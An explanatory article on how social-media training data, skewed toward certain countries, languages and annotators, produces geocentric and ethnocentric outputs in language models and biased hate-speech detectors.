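# Geocentric and ethnocentric outputs from models trained on Twitter and other social-media data

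## How a model takes its picture of the world from social-media posts

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, learns about the world from text that people wrote, including social-media posts. Far more of the people who write those posts live in some countries than in others. This affects how models answer questions that depend on place, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" The number is 911 in the United States and Mexico and 112 in Spain. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked language models this question in Spanish. One model answered only "911", which is wrong for a reader in Spain. Another, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American one.

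These are geocentric outputs. A geocentric output is an answer or image that treats one place, usually the one most common in the training data, as the default for the whole world. (Management theory uses the word for the opposite: in the typology of multinational firms from Perlmutter (1969), in *The tortuous evolution of the multinational corporation*, the geocentric firm is the one with a world-wide outlook.)

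The default can also affect advice that mentions no country. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested how often a model sends a patient to the emergency room, with 30 answers per condition. Adding one sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate from 20 to 97 per cent in Chinese and from 0 to 47 per cent in Japanese. In English it rose from 30 to 40 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The paper attributes this to the model already assuming an American patient when the question came in English. That may be right, but language must also have an effect of its own, because the Chinese version still drew emergency-room advice more than twice as often as the English one when both gave the same American location.

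An ethnocentric output is an answer, label or image that judges or depicts other groups by the norms of the group most common in the training data. One example is the use of the word "traditional" in Culture-Gen, a 2024 test by Li and colleagues in which models wrote about eight topics for different cultures. According to the summary in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), the models attached the word disproportionately to non-Western cultures. *InsideOut* (2025) connects this sort of contrast to an old idea that Western countries, above all the United States, are the model of modernity and that other countries are still moving from tradition toward it.

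The two kinds of output need different tests. A tester can mark an emergency number right or wrong because each country has a correct answer. Each use of "traditional" may be accurate on its own, so the tester has to compare many descriptions across groups to detect a slant.

### Predicting the next word

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might follow a given run of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026).

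Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training software takes a real document, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. It repeats this over a corpus of, typically, 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether or where a sentence is true, so any sentence that many people wrote gets a high probability.

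The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further, first on instructions paired with good answers and then on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and training rewards replies like the ones they chose.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

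PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, the sum runs over all of them, and p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i given the tokens before it. A model that split its probability equally among 20 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

Suppose that 100 posts complete the sentence "In an emergency, call …". Sixty give 911, 25 give 112 and 15 give other numbers. A model that learned these posts perfectly would assign a probability of 0.60 to 911, 0.25 to 112 and 0.15 to the other numbers combined. On that one token, a post with 911 has a perplexity of 1/0.60, or about 1.7, and a post with 112 has a perplexity of 4, so the minority's text counts as more unusual even when the model has learned the posts perfectly.

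The answer users get depends on how the program picks a token from these probabilities. If it samples, meaning it draws at random in proportion to them, about 600 of every 1,000 people who ask will get 911, which matches the skew in the posts. If it always takes the most likely token, all 1,000 will get 911, so the skew grows. The model still assigns probabilities to the answers in the other 40 posts, but these users never see them.

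A setting called temperature (T) offers a middle course. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, with the 15 remaining posts split evenly among three other numbers, the model outputs 911 about 84 per cent of the time.

The example includes no location. A model's probabilities depend on everything earlier in the text, so "I'm in Seville" should make 112 more likely if enough of the training text connected Spanish places with that number. The example also doesn't consider who wrote the 60 posts. If Americans wrote all 60, they supplied well over half of the posts while making up about 4 per cent of the world's people, and even perfectly faithful sampling would give most of the world the wrong number. This gap between the people who produced a body of data and the people whom others take it to represent is called population skew.

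### How posts reach a model

Outsiders used to have to guess at much of this, but two laws have helped somewhat. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). California's AB 2013 has required high-level summaries since 1 January 2026, although xAI, the developer of Grok, went to court to block it (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports on compliance in Europe.

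The simplest route is to train on the posts themselves, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has done. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) listed public posts from both platforms, including text and photos, among the training data for its first consumer AI features. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, later told Australian legislators that the Facebook data goes back to 2007, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI training data*.

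In the European Union, Meta delayed training its AI on users' posts in 2024 while regulators clarified what the law required, then went ahead in April 2025. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes the plan, which covers adults' public posts and comments and lets users object through a form. It excludes private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025), the Irish data-protection regulator then asked Meta for a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards worked.

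Companies still train models on social-media posts. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, a model with more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, lists public Instagram and Facebook posts as a source, with data running up to June 2026. Its only line on geography is "Multiple languages and geographies, including EU official languages." It doesn't give the share of posts in the mix or any country's share of the posts, so nobody outside the company can work out the population skew. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI, also includes posts from X, the former Twitter.

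Meta argued in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) that without European posts its models would misunderstand regional languages and cultures, and its 2025 announcement adds dialect, local knowledge and national styles of humour. Meta offers no measurements. The toy example supports part of the argument. If we add 50 posts from Spain, all with 112, that number appears in 75 of the 150 posts, against 60 for 911. The model has learned more about Spain, but a program that always picks the most likely number will now tell everybody to dial 112, including Americans. Extra posts can change the default answer, but the model still needs some cue about where a person is to give the right answer for that person.

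Companies without their own social-media platform probably have far fewer posts to train on. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages. Stoltz and colleagues point out that it omits pages behind a login, and therefore a lot of social media. Even without those pages, the archive favors English, which usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl. A US-centered answer from a model trained mostly on Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence of social media's influence, since news sites, blogs and wikis could also have produced it.

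Users of a platform can also influence a model when none of their writing is in its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages from links that Reddit users had posted and upvoted. Such choices can also affect later models, because developers use collections like this as examples of "high-quality" text when they train filters to select data. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that filters using Wikipedia and OpenWebText (an open imitation of the GPT-2 collection) as examples tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. This evidence comes from open datasets. Neither Meta, in its summary for Muse Spark, nor SpacexAI, in its summary for Grok, discloses whether it uses votes or likes to select training data.

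Researchers also build datasets of posts that people have labelled as, for example, hateful or harmless. Chae and Davidson, in work that Stoltz and colleagues describe, used hand-labelled posts to train existing models to recognise whether a writer supported or opposed a politician. Such a dataset can be tiny compared with a pretraining corpus and still matter a great deal, because its labels define the task. The model learns the annotators' sense of what a post means as well as the posters' language.

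Image models learn from the text that accompanies pictures. If people caption photographs of white dresses "wedding" and photographs of red saris "Indian wedding", a model trained on these pairs will draw a white dress when someone asks for a wedding, even if no one intended it. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image model, Muse Image, lists public Instagram and Facebook posts, and Meta's transparency page lists image captions among the labels that its training data may carry. Neither document mentions hashtags, which developers of earlier image models used as ready-made labels.

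The last route bypasses training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents, which can include social-media posts, and adds the best matches for the question to the model's input before it answers. A post from this morning can therefore shape an answer this afternoon, and the answer can take on the skew of whoever was posting about the subject that day.

### Writers, subjects and developers

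Whatever the route, a skewed output can have three different origins, and they call for different remedies.

A model's picture of the world depends partly on who writes the posts it is trained on. According to Ziems and colleagues, an active minority produces most web content, and that minority over-represents people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The imbalance differs from platform to platform.

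What people write about is a separate matter from where they live, because people everywhere write about American films, companies and elections. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) reviews suggestive evidence from Naous and colleagues, who found that language models favoured Western names and things in Arab settings, whether the models were trained on Arabic alone or on several languages. A shortage of Arabic writers can hardly be the whole explanation for the Arabic-only models. A likelier one is that much Arabic text, some of it presumably translated, is about the West. If so, recruiting more writers from a region would help less than one might hope.

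The remaining source is what developers select or reward. Some filters score web pages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a small language model predicts the text, and discard the pages it predicts badly. CCNet, a filtered version of Common Crawl, used small models trained on Wikipedia, and Ziems and colleagues warn that this approach removes minority dialects and smaller languages along with the junk. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), a study of social norms in GPT-4, argues that guardrails, the training meant to prevent harmful or stereotyped replies, can also carry the norms of mostly Western developers into a model.

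The best evidence for separating these origins comes from comparing models before and after post-training, since the pretraining data stay the same. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open models this way, using identical prompts. In every model family, the American answer appeared more often after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). For example, a question in Korean about "my" international dialling code produced a list with the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Post-training seems to have taught the models to offer several countries' answers. It is less clear why they so often add the United States, but the frequencies learned in pretraining may well be the reason.

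## Who writes on Twitter, Reddit and other platforms

Meta doesn't disclose who wrote the posts in its training data, so researchers have to estimate the population skew by studying the platforms themselves. They know Twitter (now X) best, largely because a research team collected every tweet posted during a 24-hour period in September 2022.

### One complete day of tweets

*Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) describes how 80 scholars collected every tweet from the 24 hours up to 15:00 UTC on 21 September 2022. Twitter's free search interface for academics didn't allow a search for all tweets, so the team searched for tweets in any of 74 language codes that did not contain a certain long random string. They ran a separate search for each of the day's 86,400 seconds, ten minutes after that second, so the collection lacks tweets that disappeared within those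 ten minutes.

A collection of one day's tweets contained 374,937,971 tweets from 40,199,195 accounts. An estimate from the same year put Twitter's monthly users at 396.5 million, so only about one user in ten posted anything that day. Fewer still wrote anything new, because 50.7 per cent of the tweets were retweets, which repeat somebody else's post. Replies made up 24.2 per cent, quotes 4.3 per cent and original posts the remaining 20.8 per cent.

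A small minority of accounts wrote most of the tweets, although the paper's figures for the size of that minority can't be right. It reports that about 175,000 accounts (0.44 per cent) produced half of all tweets and that fewer than 100 accounts produced 1 per cent, or 3.5 million. Those 100 or so accounts would each have had to post more than 35,000 tweets in one day on average, but the paper gives Twitter's daily limit as 2,400.

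The same paper allows a better estimate, because it also lists how many tweets an account needed to be among the most active. The busiest accounts, which together wrote a quarter of the tweets, sent at least 152 each. The next busiest, which wrote the second quarter, sent between 39 and 152 each, so there must have been at least 617,000 of them. Similar calculations for the other bands suggest that between 0.75 and 2.9 million accounts wrote half of all tweets, or roughly 2 to 7 per cent of the accounts that posted. The published percentages would make sense as shares of Twitter's roughly 400 million monthly users, and in that case about 4 per cent of the accounts that posted wrote half of all tweets.

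Some of the busiest accounts were probably automated. A bot-detection program gave nearly 20 per cent of the active accounts a score above 0.5, which suggests bot-like behaviour, and high scores were more common among accounts with over 1,000 posts. Researchers disagree about what counts as a bot, so the 20 per cent figure is rough. The timing of the tweets also suggests automation, because the first minute of each hour had on average 15.5 per cent more tweets than the minute before.

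Twitter assigned each tweet a language code. Fifteen codes covered 92.5 per cent of the tweets, but at least three of these don't stand for a language. One marks tweets whose language Twitter couldn't identify, and two seem to mark tweets with only a picture, a video or a link preview. All other languages made up the remaining 7.5 per cent.

Data from a single day also reflects that day's news. Of the 500 most common hashtags, 15 were about the protests in Iran after the death of Mahsa Amini. These accounted for 16.6 per cent of all uses of the 500, far more than one would expect on an ordinary day. Hashtags about politics in general accounted for 4.7 per cent.

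### A country's share of posts and its share of people

Pfeffer and colleagues found that only about 0.5 per cent of these tweets, or 1.9 million, were geotagged, meaning they carried coordinates or a place label recording where someone posted them. Of the geotagged tweets, 20 per cent came from the United States, 11 per cent from Brazil, 8 per cent from Japan, 6 per cent from Saudi Arabia and 4 per cent from India.

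To judge whether 20 per cent is a lot, we have to compare it with a reference population, the group that we want the posts to stand for. If that group is everybody in the world, the comparison is a simple ratio:

representation ratio = (country's share of posts) / (country's share of people)

The United States produced 20 per cent of the geotagged tweets and had about 4.2 per cent of the world's people in 2022, a ratio of about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that Americans posted in proportion to their numbers. India produced 4 per cent of the geotagged tweets and had nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, a ratio of about 0.22. Americans therefore produced around 21 times as many geotagged tweets per head as Indians.

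Americans were not the most over-represented people on the list, however. Japan's ratio is about 5, and Saudi Arabia, with roughly 0.4 per cent of the world's people, has a ratio of about 15. Training data made up of these tweets would still contain more than three times as many posts from the United States as from Saudi Arabia. A country's share of posts is more useful than its ratio for predicting which country's answer becomes the default, while the ratio shows whose posts are scarce relative to their population.

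Both numbers depend on who turns geotagging on. If Americans geotagged their tweets twice as often as everyone else, their true share of all tweets would be about 11 per cent and their ratio about 2.6. Pfeffer and colleagues note that geotagging is limited in many low- and middle-income countries, so India's real ratio may well be higher than 0.22.

### X in 2025 and 2026

The collection shows Twitter as it was about a month before Elon Musk bought it, and both the platform and its users have changed since. X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 520 million in December 2025, and about 350 million posts a day, according to a SpaceX filing reported by Social Media Today. That is slightly fewer posts than in 2022, from more users. It isn't clear that people write less, because the 350 million figure isn't broken down by type of post. In 2023 X reported 500 million posts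 a day, of which 300 million were quotes and reposts.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 adults in the United States between January and June 2026 and found that 18 per cent ever use X. That is about 48 million people, or a little under a tenth of X's 550 million users. The American share of geotagged tweets in 2022 was twice as high. Americans may post or geotag more than other users, or the mix of users may have changed since 2022, but we can't tell which from these figures.

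Twitter's American users have changed too. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans used the platform in 2023, compared with 19 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans in 2025. By 2026 the two parties were nearly level, at 19 and 20 per cent. Even a model's representation of a typical American on Twitter could therefore depend on which years its posts come from.

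It has become much harder for outsiders to track who writes on Twitter. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (Wong, 2026), a thesis on New Zealand English, reports that researchers could retrieve up to 10 million posts a month for free before Musk bought the company. Twitter closed free research access in 2023. The collection of a complete day of tweets in 2022 used that access through 80 academic logins in parallel, so nobody could repeat it today on the same terms.

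### Using a platform and writing on it

Surveys usually ask whether people use a platform, which is a poor guide to who writes on it. Gottfried and Park found that 21 per cent of American adults used X in 2025, but a separate survey that year found that only 10 per cent visited it daily. Men also made up a larger share of daily users than of all users. Fifteen per cent of men and 6 per cent of women visited daily, so about 71 per cent of daily users were men, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population. By the same calculation, about 62 per cent of all users in 2026 were men.

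Most tweets come from an even narrower group than Twitter's users. Pfeffer and colleagues cite an earlier Pew finding that a quarter of American users posted about 97 per cent of the tweets. A survey of users therefore mostly describes people who post little and so contribute little text to a training set.

Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* that users made 269 million TikTok posts on 10 April 2024. They worked out how TikTok numbers its videos, then requested every possible number for one full hour of that day and for one minute of each hour. They could retrieve only about 5 million of the 12 million posts from the full hour, because users had deleted many of the others or made them private.

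A country's population accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the number of posts. India, China and Cuba had the fewest posts for their size, and Monaco, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had the most. A government can quickly change who writes on a platform. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), which used TikTok's official interface for researchers, found that India supplied over 40 per cent of the sampled videos from early 2019. India banned the app in June 2020. Over the whole period India still came first, with more than 12 per cent, ahead of Indonesia and the United States, the only Western country in the top ten. The sample may be somewhat inaccurate, since Steel and colleagues point out that the official interface differs from the website and returns no posts from Canada.

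*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 61 per cent of Reddit users were male and the largest group lived in the United States, followed by the United Kingdom and Canada. It also reports that 44 per cent of users are between 18 and 29. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, describe Reddit's users as young, male, white and educated. The 2026 survey from Pew Research Center supports most of this for the United States, but not the description of them as white. It found that 25 per cent of white adults use Reddit, compared with 26 per cent of Black, 19 per cent of Hispanic and 43 per cent of Asian adults.

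The table compares the platforms. Its last four columns come from the same 2026 survey and give the percentage of each group of American adults that ever uses the platform. For Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, the table has only these American figures, which are a poor guide to users elsewhere.

| Platform | Leading countries | Main languages | All US adults | Men / women | Aged 18–29 / 65 and over | High school or less / college graduate |
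|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | US 20%, Brazil 11%, Japan 8% of geotagged tweets (2022) | 15 language codes cover 92.5% of tweets (2022) | 18 | 23 / 14 | 31 / 7 | 14 / 22 |
| Reddit | US, UK, Canada (users, 2024) | Presumably English, given the countries | 25 | 27 / 23 | 40 / 6 | 12 / 36 |
| Facebook | – | – | 70 | 63 / 77 | 69 / 59 | 67 / 70 |
| Instagram | – | – | 51 | 45 / 56 | 79 / 21 | 42 / 59 |
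| TikTok | India, Indonesia, US (videos since 2019; India banned the app in 2020) | English 15%, Spanish 9%, Arabic 5% of comments (2024) | 37 | 31 / 43 | 65 / 11 | 43 / 28 |
| YouTube | – | – | 84 | 85 / 83 | 95 / 65 | 77 / 90 |
| Weibo | China | Chinese | – | – | – | – |

In the United States, college graduates are three times as likely as people with a high-school education or less to use Reddit, but less likely to use TikTok. Men are more likely to use X, and women are more likely to use Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Even among Americans, then, a model trained on Reddit would learn from a rather different group than one trained on TikTok captions.

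On TikTok, 46 per cent of the comments consisted only of emojis. English accounted for about 28 per cent of the comments with an identified language.

### How researchers infer a writer's place and traits

Few posts come with reliable information about their author, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Geotags are the most direct evidence of location, but they are rare on Twitter and record where someone posted, which may not be where they live. TikTok attaches a country to each post, but it can be wrong if the person uses a VPN to route their traffic through another country.

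Researchers can also use the location that users type into their profiles. These claims became easier to check in November 2025, when X began to display the country or region where each account seems to operate, based on its internet addresses. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics in their profiles. X displayed a location outside the country for half of them, but the researchers chose that proportion, so it doesn't measure how common false locations are.

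Of the 4,100 mismatched accounts, 1,079 appeared to be in Europe, 1,069 in Asia and 915 in Africa, and Nigeria was the most common country. Some of these people had probably moved abroad without updating their profiles, and others may really be in the United States and using a VPN. After X revealed the locations, mismatched accounts in Africa cut their posting by 29.2 per cent and those in Asia by 24.4 per cent, relative to accounts with matching locations, while those in Europe hardly changed. This is consistent with more of the account holders in Europe having simply moved there.

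The mismatched accounts posted more about cryptocurrency and more apparent scams than the others, but were no more left- or right-leaning. A researcher who collects "American" tweets by profile location will include some of their posts and so overestimate how many of the writers are in the United States. Some of the text about American life and politics will also come from people elsewhere who write for American readers.

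Researchers often use the community a Reddit user posts in as a sign of where that user is. Wong collected 4.26 billion words from communities related to New Zealand, such as r/newzealand. People abroad can also join these communities. Posting times proved useful for spotting them, since someone who regularly posts in the middle of the New Zealand night may well live in another time zone.

Reddit users also volunteer facts about themselves, for example by writing "I'm a 25-year-old woman" before asking for advice. Researchers gathered more than 850,000 such declarations of age, gender and party from 2016 to 2020 and trained simple statistical models to predict these traits from the communities each user took part in. Given one random man and one random woman, the best model correctly identified which was which about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an older method and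 50 per cent for guessing. In the same kind of test, it distinguished users older than the median from younger ones 74 per cent of the time, and Republicans from Democrats about 71 per cent of the time.

Estimates for a whole group of users were also rough. The average error was about 11 percentage points for the share of men and women, 14 for age and 18 for party. An error of 11 points either side of the survey's figure of 61 per cent male would give a range of 50 to 72 per cent. The method is also trained only on people who declare their traits, and they may differ from those who don't. This work is better evidence of how well such inference works than of who uses Reddit.

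### Distortions in collections of posts by place

Even with perfect locations, a collection of posts from a country can misrepresent the people there, partly because a single source can supply much of the text. Suppose a small country has 1,000 geotagged tweets in a day. One account that sends 465 tweets, a daily total that many Twitter accounts reached in 2022, would supply almost half of them, and a model would learn that account's habits as if they were the country's. Researchers can limit the number of posts per account, but this discards text from places that have little to begin with.

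A group can also be over-represented without any one account standing out. If 71 per cent of a country's posts come from men, a researcher can balance the sexes by weighting each post by a woman at 50/29 (about 1.7) and each post by a man at 50/71 (about 0.7). But weighting cannot add the views of women who don't post on the platform. It also requires knowing each writer's sex, which is subject to the errors described above.

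A model trained on travellers' posts could learn a visitor's view of a country even if every geotag is correct. A German on holiday in Kenya, for example, posts about safaris and hotels with Kenyan geotags, probably in German or English. This matters most in small places with many visitors, and may partly explain why Monaco ranks so high for TikTok posts per head. Researchers can reduce the problem by using posting histories to keep only accounts that post from the same country over many months.

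Finally, the majority language tends to crowd out the others. People who speak two languages may post in the more widely spoken one to reach more readers. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* notes that TikTok users in non-English-speaking countries also use English hashtags. A collection can include the right number of people from a region but very little of the language they speak at home.

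Software that sorts posts by language can make this worse. Language-identification programs estimate how likely a text is to be in, say, English, and developers commonly discard posts that score below some threshold. Posts in a dialect or a mixture of two languages tend to score lower because they are less similar to the program's training text. If 10 per cent of English posts are in a dialect, and the filter keeps 70 per cent of those but 98 per cent of the rest, the dialect's share falls to about 7.4 per cent. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky showed in 2017 that existing programs systematically missed speakers of minority dialects and people who mix languages on Twitter. Their own program, trained on more varied text, recovered substantially more posts from under-represented groups.

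## Hate-speech detectors trained on tweets

"Paki" is a neutral abbreviation of "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom. A hate-speech detector for English posts will process both uses, and how it classifies them depends on which examples its developers collected and who labelled those examples. Platforms use these detectors to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, so a detector built on one society's norms can lead them to remove harmless posts from other societies or leave hateful ones up.

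### From keywords to a working detector

Developers usually build a detector in four steps, starting with collecting posts. Hate speech tends to make up less than 1 per cent of posts on large platforms, so most researchers search for words likely to appear in it instead of sampling at random. The makers of one widely used dataset from 2017 began with 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online database of hate-speech vocabulary, according to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019).

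Next, annotators label the posts. In the 2017 dataset, at least three online workers labeled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Developers then train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to predict these labels. They often start from a pretrained language model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Finally, a platform runs the classifier on new posts and acts on those that score above a threshold.

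The word "Paki" shows how a local norm can enter a hate-speech detector. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in several countries for hateful words used against groups there. They then collected posts, and "paki" was among the distinctive keywords in the British ones. Suppose a search for the word finds 90 insults from Britain and 10 tweets by Pakistanis about their cricket team. British annotators will label the 90 as hateful, and perhaps some of the 10. A classifier trained on these labels learns that the word nearly always signals hate, and may flag a harmless tweet by a cricket fan in Lahore.

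A hate-speech detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless post and a false negative when it misses a hateful one. It may miss a hateful post, for example, because the slur is common only in a country that the training data hardly covers.

### Whose tweets the datasets contain

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, looked for public hate-speech datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They found 143 and kept the 75 that were documented, available and actually about hate speech. Of these, 29 (39 per cent) were in English, as were 41 per cent of the labelled posts. That is a smaller share than in 2016, when every dataset they found was in English. Twitter was a source for 48 of the 75, including 11 of the 12 Arabic ones.

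To find out where each tweet's author lived, the team needed the tweet's ID, which datasets often leave out to protect privacy. With the ID, they could ask Twitter for the tweet's geotag and the location in its author's profile. They used the geotag if there was one, and otherwise used Google's software to convert the profile location into a country. In a manual check of 50 locations per language, the software was right 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

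Missing tweets were the bigger problem. The English datasets hold about 623,000 posts, but the team obtained ID numbers for only 156,000 and geographical information for 64,000. They could locate about 50,000, or 8 per cent of the English posts, compared with 52 per cent for Arabic and 27 per cent for Spanish. The English results could be skewed if, for example, Americans fill in their profiles more often than Indians do.

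Tonneau and colleagues compared the located authors with three reference populations. The first was everyone who tweeted in the language during the 24-hour collection from September 2022. The second was each country's Facebook and Instagram users, as counted by Facebook's advertising tool. The third was speakers of the language, including second-language speakers for English but only native speakers for Arabic and Spanish. The table shows the main differences from the two broader populations, social-media users and speakers.

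| Language | Where most located authors live | Other over-represented countries | Under-represented countries include |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom | Australia, Canada | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | Jordan | Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, to a lesser extent | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | – | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Some of this skew comes from Twitter itself and some from the researchers who chose the tweets. For English, a country's share of the tweet authors in the datasets closely followed its share of Twitter's English-language users, with a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that researchers who searched Twitter in English mostly reproduced its mix of countries. But the shares could still differ despite the high correlation. If the United States had 40 per cent of the users and 60 per cent of the tweet authors in the datasets,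 and every other country's share shrank in proportion, the correlation would still be close to 1. The team found large gaps between the English datasets and Twitter. American search terms could produce such gaps unintentionally, and the English datasets are almost never described as focusing on a country.

The correlations were much lower for Spanish (0.43) and Arabic (0.21), largely because researchers had deliberately targeted particular countries. A single dataset of 403,688 tweets from Jordanian cities supplies 84 per cent of the labelled Arabic posts. Chile ranks high in Spanish because one team searched for Chilean slang. I worry less about this kind of skew, since a developer who knows that the tweets are Jordanian can decide whether they suit a detector for Egypt.

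### Whose norms the labels carry

Developers who use English datasets usually can't make that decision, because none of the English datasets in the survey reports where both its posts and its annotators came from. Posts and annotators can come from quite different places. In one large, popular English dataset, 48 per cent of the annotators were from Venezuela.

Lee and colleagues tested how much an annotator's country affects hate-speech labels by having people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa label the same 1,580 English posts. Five annotators in each country labelled each post, and the majority vote became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed most often, on 83.7 per cent, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 per cent. Pairs of countries agreed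 less, on average, than randomly mixed groups of annotators did, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't only chance. One post from Singapore complained that Malays had a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British majorities labelled it hateful, but the Singaporean majority didn't.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared existing labels with the opinions of volunteers around the world, using 300 posts from DynaHate, a dataset of invented posts with mostly British annotators. The labels correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of people from English-speaking countries and at 0.39 with those of people from Latin America. The true difference is probably smaller, because the English-speaking group gave 4,025 ratings, about 13 per post, while the Latin Americans gave 65. The Latin American average for a post therefore usually comes from one person, and this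 noise lowers the correlation.

The same fault can occur within one country. Sap and colleagues studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model based on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. In the 2017 dataset, tweets more likely to be in the dialect were also more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42).

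A classifier trained on that dataset wrongly marked 46.3 per cent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in the English typical of white Americans. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity, because it was higher for African American English (94.3 per cent, compared with 87.5). Presumably the annotators had labelled most of the dialect's tweets "offensive", so a classifier that nearly always predicts that label will usually match them. A second classifier, trained on the dataset with many Venezuelan annotators, wrongly marked 26.0 per cent of the dialect's tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others.

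Estimates of dialect can be wrong, so Sap and colleagues also used tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was African American. This is evidence of bias only if African Americans' tweets are not more offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues explicitly assume. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern with classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

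An experiment suggests that annotators are part of the cause. Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 tweets, telling some of them the likely dialect and asking others to consider the author's likely race. Without a hint, workers judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 33.1 per cent with the dialect hint and 30.1 per cent with the race hint. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but that wouldn't explain the high rate without a hint.

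Recruiting annotators by race may not be enough to fix the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' own race made no difference to their ratings of posts in African American English, contrary to what the researchers had expected. However, annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as racist.

### Finding the words a model misjudges

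Such errors are harder to find in countries for which nobody has labelled any tweets. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing so and tests it on Perspective. This widely used tool from Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company, rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A sentence with the Hindi insult "madarchod" scored 0.10, and the same sentence with an equivalent English insult scored 0.97.

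The team took 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and had Perspective score them. For each country they then looked for words that were unusually common in the tweets with high scores:

z = [ ln(odds of the word in toxic tweets) − ln(odds of the word in other tweets) ] / standard error

A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words, with a small correction for how common the word is in general. If a word appears 300 times per million words in toxic tweets and 100 times per million in the others, the numerator, the difference in log odds, is ln 3, or about 1.1. Dividing by the standard error keeps out rare words, for which a ratio of 3 to 1 could easily be chance.

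Common English swear words would dominate such a list for every country, so the team kept only words that were also more frequent in one country's toxic tweets than expected from a comparison with the other countries. This left from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India.

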